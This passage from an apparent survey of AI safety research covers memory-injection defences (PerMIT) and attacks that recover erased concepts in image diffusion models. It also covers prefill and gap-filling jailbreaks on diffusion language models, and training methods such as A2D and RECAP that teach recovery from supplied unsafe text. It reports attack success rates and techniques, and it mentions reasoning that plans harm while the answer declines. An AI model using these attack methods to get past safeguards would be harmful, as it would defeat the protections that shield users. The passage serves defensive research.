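The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, concerns the agent's behaviour as a whole. Imagine two runs, $R_1$ and $R_2$, with the same user inputs, the same starting point for the protected agent and the same random choices, but different untrusted content in memory. Let $D$ be the complete record of what the interface displayed and what the gate decided, and let $B$ be the sequence of the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

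$$D(R_1) = D(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; B(R_1) = B(R_2).$$

If one store contains a hostile email and the other a harmless one, the agent behaves the same way unless the display record shows the difference. Untrusted memory therefore cannot influence the agent without leaving a trace that someone can inspect.

The researchers used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, to check the core of both proofs for a single user. The proofs assume that the software labels each source correctly, that stored items can't change, and that the gate displays them faithfully. The proofs do not show that the person or model at the gate will decide well.

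Jiang and colleagues tested the design on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted text stays dormant in memory until a later session. Without a defence, attack success ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 80% for Kimi-K2.5 with some kinds of memory. With PerMIT and a verifying model at the gate, no attack succeeded on any of the four models. When the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, so much of the protection came from the restricted interface.

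The choice of verifier affects how useful the agent remains. On a combined score for seven memory abilities, Kimi-K2.5 scored 90 when the gate always decided correctly and 50 when a small Qwen model made the decisions. The paper leaves open whether attackers could do better by tailoring their text to the verifier.

An intact record with a known source can still lead to harm, because trust in PerMIT concerns a value's origin and permission, not whether it is correct. An approval applies to an exact value and a particular tool, with no limit on time, task or purpose. Suppose the user in the supplier example confirms the account number for the payment tool in May. In July, the agent can use the same number without asking again and send the payment to the obsolete account, even though both theorems are satisfied.

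The proofs also don't protect against a harmful instruction typed in the user's name. The smart-home rule in MemSecBench came through an ordinary user interaction, so PerMIT would treat it as trusted. In the case of the 120 deleted jobs, a provenance check would have correctly confirmed that the user had made the earlier request, but the model wrongly treated that request as current permission.

PerMIT can also share confirmed entries between users, and an entry that enough users have confirmed becomes available to everyone without a further check. In a trial with 12 planted instructions, none became available to everyone. The paper's simulations show that the risk of a bad entry reaching everyone rises when users tend to make the same mistakes. A likely example is an instruction that was correct when users confirmed it but later became outdated, since they would all have had good reason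 to accept it. Attaching an expiry date and a purpose to each approval would catch some of these cases, but users would have to confirm entries more often.

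## Chosen noise and partly written text in diffusion models

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so anyone who supplies part of its reply usually supplies the beginning. A diffusion model works on all of its output at once, so someone can choose the starting noise, supply a half-finished picture, or set a few words in the middle of a reply.

### From noise to picture

Most of the image experiments below use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022 that is well behind current generators. An encoder compresses each picture into a latent, an array of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and a decoder turns latents back into pictures. During training, the software takes the latent $z_0$ of a real picture and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

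$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step, $T$. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ takes $z_t$, the step number and a text prompt $c$, and learns to estimate the noise.

To make a new picture, the sampler draws an initial latent $z_T$, in which every number comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At each step the network estimates the noise, and removing it gives a guess at the finished latent:

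$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The sampler then puts back a slightly smaller amount of the estimated noise and repeats the process:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

With this common method, known as DDIM, all the randomness is in the initial latent, so the same latent and prompt always give the same picture.

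Because each step is a fixed calculation, software can also run the steps approximately in reverse. This process, called inversion, starts from a picture and finds an initial latent that leads back to it. Image editors use it to regenerate a photograph with a changed prompt. Inversion is approximate because each reverse step needs a noise estimate for a latent that the software has not yet computed, so the software uses the estimate from the neighbouring step instead.

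### Erasing a concept

Developers may want to release a model that can't depict nudity, imitate a living artist or draw a copyrighted character. Retraining on filtered pictures is expensive, so many use concept erasure, which edits the finished model to stop it depicting one thing while keeping its other abilities. One method, ESD, fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept when the prompt names it. UCE directly recalculates the weights through which the prompt influences the picture. Receler trains small added modules, partly on adversarial prompts that try to bring the concept back. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at producing them.

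Most of these methods start from the concept's name, and so does the usual test. The tester types the name, samples ordinary noise and checks the picture the model generates. A model can pass because it no longer connects the word "church" with churches, even if it could still generate a picture of one.

### Is a chosen latent off-trajectory?

A chosen initial latent may not resemble one that the sampler would draw, and its length is easy to check. Under the sampler's distribution, the squared length of a latent $z$ is the sum of 16,384 squared numbers, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum averages 16,384 with a standard deviation of about 181. The length is therefore close to $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and practically every draw has a length between 125 and 131.

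The point with the highest density lies nowhere near there. The density is

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-8192}\, e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2},$$

which is greatest when every number is zero. Yet the sampler practically never draws anything close to the all-zero latent, because there is almost no room around it. The volume available at length $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{16{,}383}$, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$, and their product peaks at about 128. A biased coin behaves similarly. If heads comes up 60% of the time, all heads is the single most probable result of 16,384 tosses, but nobody will ever see it. An unusually high likelihood can therefore be as clear a sign of an off-trajectory latent as an unusually low one.

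This affects how to read an early study of erasure. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, proposed that a model which has truly erased a concept should have no high-likelihood latent that leads to a good picture of it. They scored latents by negative log-likelihood, which for this model is

$$-\log p(z) \approx 15{,}056 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The score depends only on the length of the latent vector. A typical draw scores about 23,250. The all-zero latent scores about 15,000, nominally the best possible, but it produced a poor picture for the prompt "cat". The researchers therefore judged latents by how close their scores were to those of ordinary noise.

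In one example, a picture of a church was inverted through a model whose ability to generate churches had supposedly been removed. The resulting latent scored 23,050, corresponding to a length of about 126.4. A random draw would be at least that far from 128 about 3% of the time, so the length is unremarkable.

However, a latent can have a typical length without being a typical sample. A latent in which every number is 1 has a length of exactly 128 and an ordinary likelihood, but the sampler would never produce it. *There and Back Again* (2024) reports that the numbers in inverted latents are much more correlated than those in real noise, and that traces of the original picture can be visible in them. Inverted latents can therefore be off-trajectory even when their likelihood is normal.

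The prompt also matters because it is part of the state. With an empty prompt, few random latents would lead to a church. If the prompt names the concept, latents that lead to it may be fairly common even after erasure, as the rates for ordinary prompts below show.

### What a reconstruction proves

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, including nudity, churches and the style of Van Gogh. The edited models closely rebuilt the original pictures from inverted latents. A classifier found the concept in at least 76% of the reconstructions for every method, about as often as with the unedited model.

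They also measured how far the latents' scores were from those of ordinary noise, for both pictures of the concept and unrelated photographs. If erasure had moved the concept to improbable latents, the ratio of these two distances should have risen. For parachutes, the ratio was 2.17 before erasure and between 1.77 and 2.43 afterwards, depending on the erasure method. For each picture they examined more closely, they found at least ten well-separated latents from which the model reproduced it, so blocking a single latent would achieve little.

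Rusanovsky and colleagues concluded that the models had not forgotten the concepts. But an inverted latent retains much of the picture, so a successful reconstruction may show only that the steps are reversible. In one test, the researchers cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model rebuilt the shuffled picture poorly, but when they put the patches back in order, the similarity to the caption "church" was only 10% lower than the original's. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that inversion can give recognisable pictures of a target even with an untrained network, although the latents then become far too short, so these false cases can be detected.

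The experiments lack a comparison with a model that never saw a church in training. If such a model rebuilt churches from inverted latents as often as the erased models do, the reconstructions would not be evidence that the erased models retain the concept. Anyone who inverts a picture already has it, so the practical risk is mainly that they could produce new variations of it.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

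Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept but could still draw it. In removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever state it starts from. They tested seven erasure methods with several probes, using ten objects and three art styles.

Their noise-based probe adds extra random noise after each denoising step, rather than searching for a special latent. The added noise makes the process explore more widely, so it may produce pictures it would otherwise miss. They made 24 attempts per prompt with different amounts of noise, and a separate model, CLIP, picked the picture that best matched the concept's name.

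In another probe, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. This is the closest visual equivalent of a partial-turn prefill. For five of the methods, the table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object. RECE and STEREO both search for inputs that bring the concept back, then erase those too.

| Method | Concept named | Extra noise, best of 24 | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Unrelated objects |
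|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, text layers only | 3.6 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The results with extra noise look worse than they are, because choosing the best of 24 attempts raises the success rate by itself. If each attempt with UCE had an independent 4.4% chance of showing the object, at least one of 24 would succeed 66% of the time. A standard sampler that adds an ordinary amount of noise at every step also reached 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for this version of ESD, so much of the rise can occur without unusual noise. But in some individual cases, extra noise brought back a church when two optimised searches had failed, even with STEREO and gradient ascent.

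Half-finished pictures were more effective, and the concept came back more often when the original model handed over the picture later, just as longer harmful openings work better on language models. This must be partly because the original model had already sketched the object. But the sketch doesn't guarantee that the edited model will finish it, since the model edited by gradient ascent completed the object in only 3.2% of cases. That model had also lost much of its ability to draw unrelated objects, so its low figures may reflect general damage as well as targeted removal. Lu and colleagues found that the methods that resisted the probes best also tended to do the most damage to the model's ability to draw other concepts.

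### Three kinds of input and a repair

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model edited to erase a concept can still generate it from three kinds of input: text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. A learned embedding is an artificial word that software fits to reference pictures, for example to let people generate pictures of their own dog. The benchmark uses ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, and measures the concept reproduction rate, which is the percentage of pictures in which an object detector finds the erased concept. The unedited model's rate was 96.1% with ordinary prompts.

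| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt naming the concept | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
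| The same, with the repair described below | 35.1 | 54.4 | 42.2 |

Receler protects best against attacks similar to those it was trained on. It was trained on adversarial prompts, and they do not raise its rate at all. It partly resists learned embeddings, which also enter through the text, but offers almost no protection against inverted latents.

With an inverted latent, the erased concept appeared less often when the prompt named it than when the prompt was empty, although the rate stayed above 50%. In an ordinary model, naming a concept normally makes it more likely to appear. Here the name seems to trigger the avoidance learned during erasure, while an empty prompt does not.

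Weng and colleagues also propose a repair, IRECE, which works while the model runs and needs no retraining. At one early step, it uses the model's cross-attention, which links words to regions of the picture, to find where the concept is forming. It marks those regions in a mask $M$ and replaces them with fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$:

$$z_t^{*} = (1-M)\odot z_t + M\odot \xi.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so everything outside the mask stays the same. The erased model then continues and must redraw the masked region without the supplied information. In the weakest setting, inverted latents with an empty prompt, the repair cut the reproduction rate by 40.5 to 57.8 percentage points. Airplanes, birds and ships mostly disappeared, while cats, dogs and horses usually turned into something else.

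Between a third and just over half of the pictures still contained the concept. The method also requires knowing the concept in advance and depends on the attention maps to locate it. But replacing part of the supplied latent often removed the concept, which supports the view that much of the concept came from that latent.

### Text with gaps

Diffusion language models apply the same approach to text. LLaDA and Dream, two open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, start with a reply made up entirely of mask markers. At each step the model computes probabilities for every masked position, and the sampler commits tokens to some of them. If $x$ is the request and $y_S$ the tokens already in place at a set of positions $S$, the prediction for a masked position $i$ is

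$$q_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_S).$$

The sampler may fill positions from left to right, at random, or wherever the model is most confident. Training masks a random share of each text and teaches the model to restore it. The model is therefore used to replies with gaps in arbitrary places, and a supplied fragment can sit anywhere. A harmful fragment is off-trajectory because of its content rather than its position.

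In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fragment's position matters. Before generation began, they placed a short phrase of agreement or refusal in a 128-token reply to each StrongREJECT request. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | An eighth of the way in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
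| LLaDA, safety-trained, agreeing | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, safety-trained, agreeing | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA, base model, refusing | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream, base model, refusing | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

An inserted phrase has the largest effect at the start of the reply, as in ordinary language models. But inserting an agreeing phrase three quarters of the way through still raised LLaDA's rate from 1.3% to 29.7%. A left-to-right model would have refused long before reaching that point. In one published example, LLaDA's reply begins with a full refusal but gives harmful instructions after the inserted phrase.

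Diffusion models don't have to generate tokens in order of position, and the first few steps matter as well as the first few positions. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety-trained versions of LLaDA with their base model on harmful answers to 150 requests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety-trained models and the base model was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly, whether the sampler filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random.

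### Training on every pattern of gaps

A2D, the method that Jeung and colleagues propose, trains the model from states partway through a harmful answer. The software takes an answer $y$, draws a masking rate between almost 0 and 1, and masks each token with that probability. The target for each masked position $i$ is

$$y_i^{*} = \begin{cases} e & \text{if the answer is harmful,}\\ y_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

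where $e$ is the marker that ends a text. If positions 5, 9 and 30 of a harmful answer are blank, for example, the model learns to put the end marker in all three. With safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, it learns to restore the original words. Because the masking rate varies so widely, the training covers nearly empty replies, nearly complete ones and everything between.

The researchers fine-tuned three safety-trained models on 30,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests before and after A2D. In the last row, the attack gives the model harmful text with gaps to fill.

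| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 14.6 → 2.1 | 12.7 → 5.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| Disguised request (ReNeLLM) | 56.5 → 16.7 | 58.3 → 22.1 | 41.5 → 9.4 |
| Supplied opening | 69.6 → 1.9 | 67.7 → 3.8 | 64.0 → 0.0 |
| Supplied text with gaps | 82.9 → 1.3 | 82.7 → 3.5 | 84.4 → 0.0 |

Ordinary refusal training helped LLaDA much less in the last two tests, leaving the rates at 65.8% and 79.6%. A2D's gain therefore comes from the states it used, not just from more safety training. After A2D, disguised requests succeeded more often than supplied text, probably because a disguised request hides its purpose, while harmful text in the reply is explicit.

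The protection also held under five different filling orders. In a harder test, the researchers supplied an entire harmful answer except for one sentence. Dream never filled the gap harmfully after A2D, but did so in more than 60% of cases after each of the other training methods. Most of these attacks predate A2D, so the results provide little evidence about attacks designed specifically against it.

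The training lowered LLaDA's mathematics score by less than one percentage point. None of the three models refused the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest. Of 70 longer harmless requests, LLaDA answered 47.1% after A2D, down from 55.7%, while LLaDA-1.5 answered 54.3%, up from 45.7%.

A2D also makes refusals faster, because the software can stop before writing anything if the model gives the end marker a high probability in the first position at the first step. With a threshold of 0.9, this made refusals six times faster, and the software wrongly rejected 1.6% of harmless requests.

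### Refusals that fade before they are written

Diffusion models make provisional predictions for words that the sampler has not yet fixed, and such predictions are mostly unavailable in left-to-right models. Wang and colleagues used these predictions to check whether unsafe answers ever came close to being refusals. They compiled a list of refusal words for each model and tracked the first 16 positions. They counted a signal as present if a refusal word was ever the model's top prediction at one of these positions. They measured persistence as the longest run of steps for which the combined probability of refusal words stayed above a threshold.

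| Model and outcome | Signal present | Refusal word committed | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe answer | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answer | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe answer | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answer | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

In almost every unsafe answer, a refusal word was the leading candidate at some point. This bears on the earlier question of whether a model still detects harm while it complies. The tests on Gemma-2 inserted a turn marker or asked the model to judge its own text, but these models showed signs of refusal without either. However, the threshold for a signal is low, since one appearance at any of 16 positions is enough. Dream's list also includes ordinary words such as "really" and "information", so some of its signals may be unrelated to refusal.

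Timing made a large difference. When the researchers committed a leading refusal word in the first few steps, the base models became safer, but after about step 8 the benefit had nearly gone. Their method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, builds on this result. It watches the first positions during the early steps and commits a refusal word if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

- the combined probability of refusal words exceeds a threshold
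- it also exceeds the combined probability of agreeing words by a set margin
- a refusal word is among the model's leading candidates

The method changes no weights, and its gains are modest. On HarmBench requests with supplied text and gaps, it reduced the attack success rate from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. On plain StrongREJECT requests, LLaDA's rate rose slightly, from 1.3% to 1.6%. Accuracy on mathematics and news classification hardly changed, but these tasks would not reveal over-refusal.

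These figures can't be compared with A2D's. Before any defence, LLaDA failed 40.5% of the time in this study and 82.9% in the A2D study, although both used the same type of attack on HarmBench. The tests evidently differed in other ways, such as the criteria for counting an answer as harmful.

### Removing an ability and governing its use

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place and is meant to control when the model uses it. If a supplied fragment leads to a dangerous answer, the training did not cover that state, and the developer can try to extend it, as A2D does. Concept erasure is meant to remove the model's ability to produce the concept. If the model can still draw the concept from even one starting state, the ability remains, provided that state did not already contain the concept.

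That condition is harder to meet with pictures than with text, because an inverted latent or a half-finished picture may already contain much of what the tester is looking for. A phrase that only agrees to help contains no dangerous information, so any that follows must come from the model.

Many erasure methods resemble refusal training more than removal. They respond to the concept's name, work well when the request is made in the usual form and fail when it is made another way. Removing more of the ability protects more broadly but, as the results for gradient ascent show, can damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

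How much of an erased concept remains may also depend on the concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a few dozen features of the concept, taken from the original model, to the erased models' internal activations during generation. They didn't change the prompt or the noise. In the better of two versions of the test, bicycles returned in 81% to 100% of pictures for the five erasure methods they could test, while Monet's style didn't return in any pictures for any of the six methods. Nudity returned in roughly half to three quarters of pictures.

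Here too the tester supplies part of the answer, because the added features come from a model that still has the concept. Shi and colleagues therefore treat a recovery as evidence that the erased model responds to those features, not as proof that it had kept the concept. The zeros for Monet do not prove removal either, since other features might have worked, and the detector recognised Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's own attempts at it.

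## Training models to recover from supplied states

Since 2024, researchers have also trained left-to-right models to recover from partly harmful text, as A2D does with diffusion models. Their methods differ in where the unsafe text comes from and how the model learns to recover from it, but most follow the same basic procedure.

### The common recipe

1. Take a harmful request and put the model in an unsafe state, by supplying the start of a harmful answer or of reasoning that leads to one.
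2. Show the model a safe continuation, or let it generate several and reward the safe ones.
3. Train only on the tokens that come after the supplied text.

Let $x$ be the request, $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. The supervised version of the recipe minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

The harmful tokens are part of the state, but training computes no loss on them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the whole sequence would add the term $-\log \pi_\theta(h_{\le k} \mid x)$, and minimising it would make the model more likely to write the harmful opening itself.

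Training on whole sequences could produce more harmful answers than no recovery training. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer in 0.1% of runs and never recovers. If training on whole sequences made it begin a harmful answer in 50% of runs and recover in 95% of those, the share of runs ending in a harmful answer would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. The expert corrections for software agents described earlier also leave the student's own mistakes out of the loss.

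### Harmful openings followed by refusals

Qi and colleagues used the supervised version in 2024. They gave an extreme example of the problem they wanted to fix. A model might never write the first token of a harmful answer, yet be certain to write the rest once that token is in place:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0.$$

The model never produces the harmful answer in normal use, but it gives the full answer to anyone who supplies one token. Only training that starts after $h_1$ can change the second factor.

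Their dataset had 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The refusals came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve, and the harmful answers from a copy whose safeguards they had removed. Whenever training used an example, it drew a length $k$, which was 0 half of the time and otherwise any number from 1 to 100 with equal probability. The model then learned to refuse straight after the first $k$ harmful tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. To preserve its normal behaviour, the researchers mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers $y'$:

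$$\min_\theta\; 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI with openings of different lengths.

| Supplied opening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

An altered GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the test openings, so the model had not merely learned to recognise the writer of its training examples. But the openings were all well within the 100 tokens used in training. The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, as expected if training had affected those positions. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

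Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's original training data, so they could only train a finished chat model further on their examples. The examples also only teach the model to switch from compliance to refusal. They don't teach it to start helping after it has begun to refuse a harmless request.

### How RECAP works

RECAP, which *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* introduced in October 2025, trains both kinds of turn. It uses reinforcement learning, so nobody has to write the recovery. The main experiments trained two reasoning models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen with 14 billion, on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematical problems. The procedure was as follows:

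1. **Unsafe reasoning for harmful prompts.** A weakly aligned 7B model wrote five traces for each prompt, and a safety classifier selected an unsafe one.
2. **Refusal reasoning for harmless prompts.** The researchers fine-tuned the same 7B model on safety examples alone until it refused too readily, then collected its reasoning.
3. **Insertion.** They placed the first 500 words of this reasoning at the start of the trace for half of the harmful and harmless prompts. The mathematical problems had no supplied reasoning.
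4. **Generation.** The model continued each prompt 16 times, finishing the trace and writing an answer.
5. **Reward.** One model scored the safety of the answers to harmful prompts, another scored helpfulness on the harmless ones, and a program checked the mathematics. The reasoning itself earned nothing.
6. **Update.** Training made tokens from the better continuations more likely and tokens from the worse ones less likely, starting with the first token after the supplied text.

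Let $R_i$ be the reward of continuation $i$. Its normalised advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all continuations of the same prompt. Leaving aside a rule that limits the size of each update, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i \sum_{t>k} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t}).$$

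Here $o_i$ is the whole response including the supplied part, $k$ is the length of the supplied part, and $N$ is the number of tokens the model generated itself.

### An example from starting state to update

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read another person's email, and the supplied reasoning contains the start of a plan for doing so. For simplicity, this example uses four continuations from the model instead of 16, and the rewards are invented.

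| Continuation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: reconsiders in the trace and declines | 0.9 | +0.98 |
| B: keeps planning in the trace, then declines in the answer | 0.9 | +0.98 |
| C: gives vague, partial instructions | 0.3 | −0.70 |
| D: gives full instructions | 0.1 | −1.26 |

The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.357, so A's advantage is $(0.9 - 0.55)/0.357 = 0.98$.

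All four continuations start from the same state, the end of the supplied text. If their first tokens all differ, each continuation raises or lowers the logit of its own first token and slightly shifts all the other logits. Because the advantages add up to zero, these side effects cancel, and the total push on each of the four logits equals its continuation's advantage in the table (before division by $N$). The first token of A's recovery gets a push of +0.98 even if the model gave it a probability of only 1%.

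Training can reward a recovery only if the model produces one. If all four continuations gave full instructions, or all four were equally safe, they would earn the same reward. Every difference from the mean would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. RECAP therefore discards a prompt when every reward is zero or every reward is above a threshold. Starting states are useful when the model recovers from them only some of the time.

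The example also shows what would happen if the update included the supplied text. All four responses share that text, so its total weight in RECAP's formula would be $0.98 + 0.98 - 0.70 - 1.26 = 0$, and at the first update it would have no effect. But this depends on giving every token equal weight. Some versions of the algorithm, including the one in *Self-ReSET*, first average over the length of each response. If A and B have 400 tokens each and C and D have 800, the weight on each supplied token becomes

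$$\frac{1.96}{400} - \frac{1.96}{800} = +0.00245.$$

That is positive, so training would make the unsafe reasoning more likely just because refusals are shorter than instructions. Both methods avoid this problem by excluding the supplied tokens.

A and B get the same advantage, although B planned the intrusion throughout its trace. A reward based only on the answer can't distinguish a model whose reasoning changed from one that changed only its answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps RECAP's supplied reasoning for half the training data but also scores the reasoning the model adds.

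### What RECAP achieved

The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The first four rows give the percentage of safe answers, the next two give the percentage of helpful answers to harmless prompts, and the last three give math scores.

| Test | Llama 8B: untrained | Ordinary | RECAP | Qwen 14B: untrained | Ordinary | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
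| StrongREJECT, unsafe reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress, disguised requests | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Fortress, harmless requests | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
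| GSM8K | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

On plain harmful requests, ordinary training already scored close to the maximum, so a developer who tested only those would see almost no reason to use RECAP. But when the trace started with unsafe reasoning, about 20% of answers were unsafe after ordinary training, compared with 1–2% after RECAP. The supplied unsafe reasoning came from a 1.5B model that had not written any of the training text.

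RECAP improved safety without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Ordinary training made the Llama model refuse more of them, and RECAP reversed that increase. The Qwen model rarely refused them to begin with, so it had little room to improve. The differences in mathematics scores are mostly small and show no sign of a loss, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

The safety gain does not seem to come from lenient grading by GPT-4o. Three people rated 250 answers and found 82.0% safe after ordinary training and 92.8% after RECAP, almost the same as GPT-4o's 82.4% and 93.6%. In 69% of cases, the models first showed signs of reconsidering after the first quarter of the reasoning they added to the supplied text. A model that had only learned to spot the end of an inserted passage would probably reconsider sooner.

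A later comparison was less favourable to RECAP. *Self-ReSET*, which proposes a competing method that starts training from the model's own unsafe reasoning, reports results for three models retrained with RECAP on 3,000 prompts. On WildJailbreak, RECAP beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 4.4 and 5.2 points on two DeepSeek-trained models but was 2.6 points worse on Qwen3-8B. In RECAP's own paper, the gain on a Qwen3 model half that size was about 10 points. The two teams used different training prompts, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the true gain may lie between the two papers' results. RECAP's advantage on disguised requests evidently depends on the setup.

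### How much flawed reasoning to supply

The RECAP researchers also varied the share of prompts that came with supplied reasoning and the length of that reasoning. For these tests, they trained the Llama model on the 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts, without mathematics, and supplied reasoning only for the harmful ones.

| Setting | Safe, unsafe reasoning supplied | Safe, WildJailbreak | Helpful, XSTest |
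|---|---|---|---|
| No supplied reasoning | 87.5 | 69.2 | 90.4 |
| Share: 25% | 95.2 | 67.2 | 96.0 |
| Share: 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 92.0 |
| Share: 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| Share: 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
| Length: 100 words | 93.0 | 73.9 | 92.4 |
| Length: 300 words | 96.8 | 79.5 | 92.0 |
| Length: 500 words | 98.4 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| Length: 700 words | 97.1 | 80.6 | 86.8 |

Supplying reasoning for 25% of harmful prompts in training captures most of the benefit on tests with supplied reasoning. On disguised requests, where the model writes the whole trace, the best share was 75%, and the score fell when every harmful prompt had supplied reasoning. The researchers attribute this drop to the model getting no practice at starting well when it trains only from bad starts. They chose 50% as a compromise because helpfulness declined as the share rose. Very long supplied passages also reduced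 helpfulness. The experiment supplied no refusal reasoning for harmless prompts, so nothing in it counteracted the model's caution.

Whether the supplied reasoning is safe or unsafe matters more than how much is supplied. When the researchers supplied safe reasoning for the harmful prompts during training, the share of safe answers on plain StrongREJECT requests fell to 71.9%, compared with 97.4% when they supplied nothing. When the test requests came with unsafe reasoning already in the trace, the share fell from 82.4% to 57.8%. If the supplied reasoning already leads toward refusal, the model earns its reward by continuing it, so training never rewards the model for starting a safe argument or abandoning an unsafe one. Earlier, weaker models gave safer answers when safe reasoning from a stronger model was placed in their traces, but supplying safe reasoning during training made answers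 less safe.

### AdvChain: examples of correction

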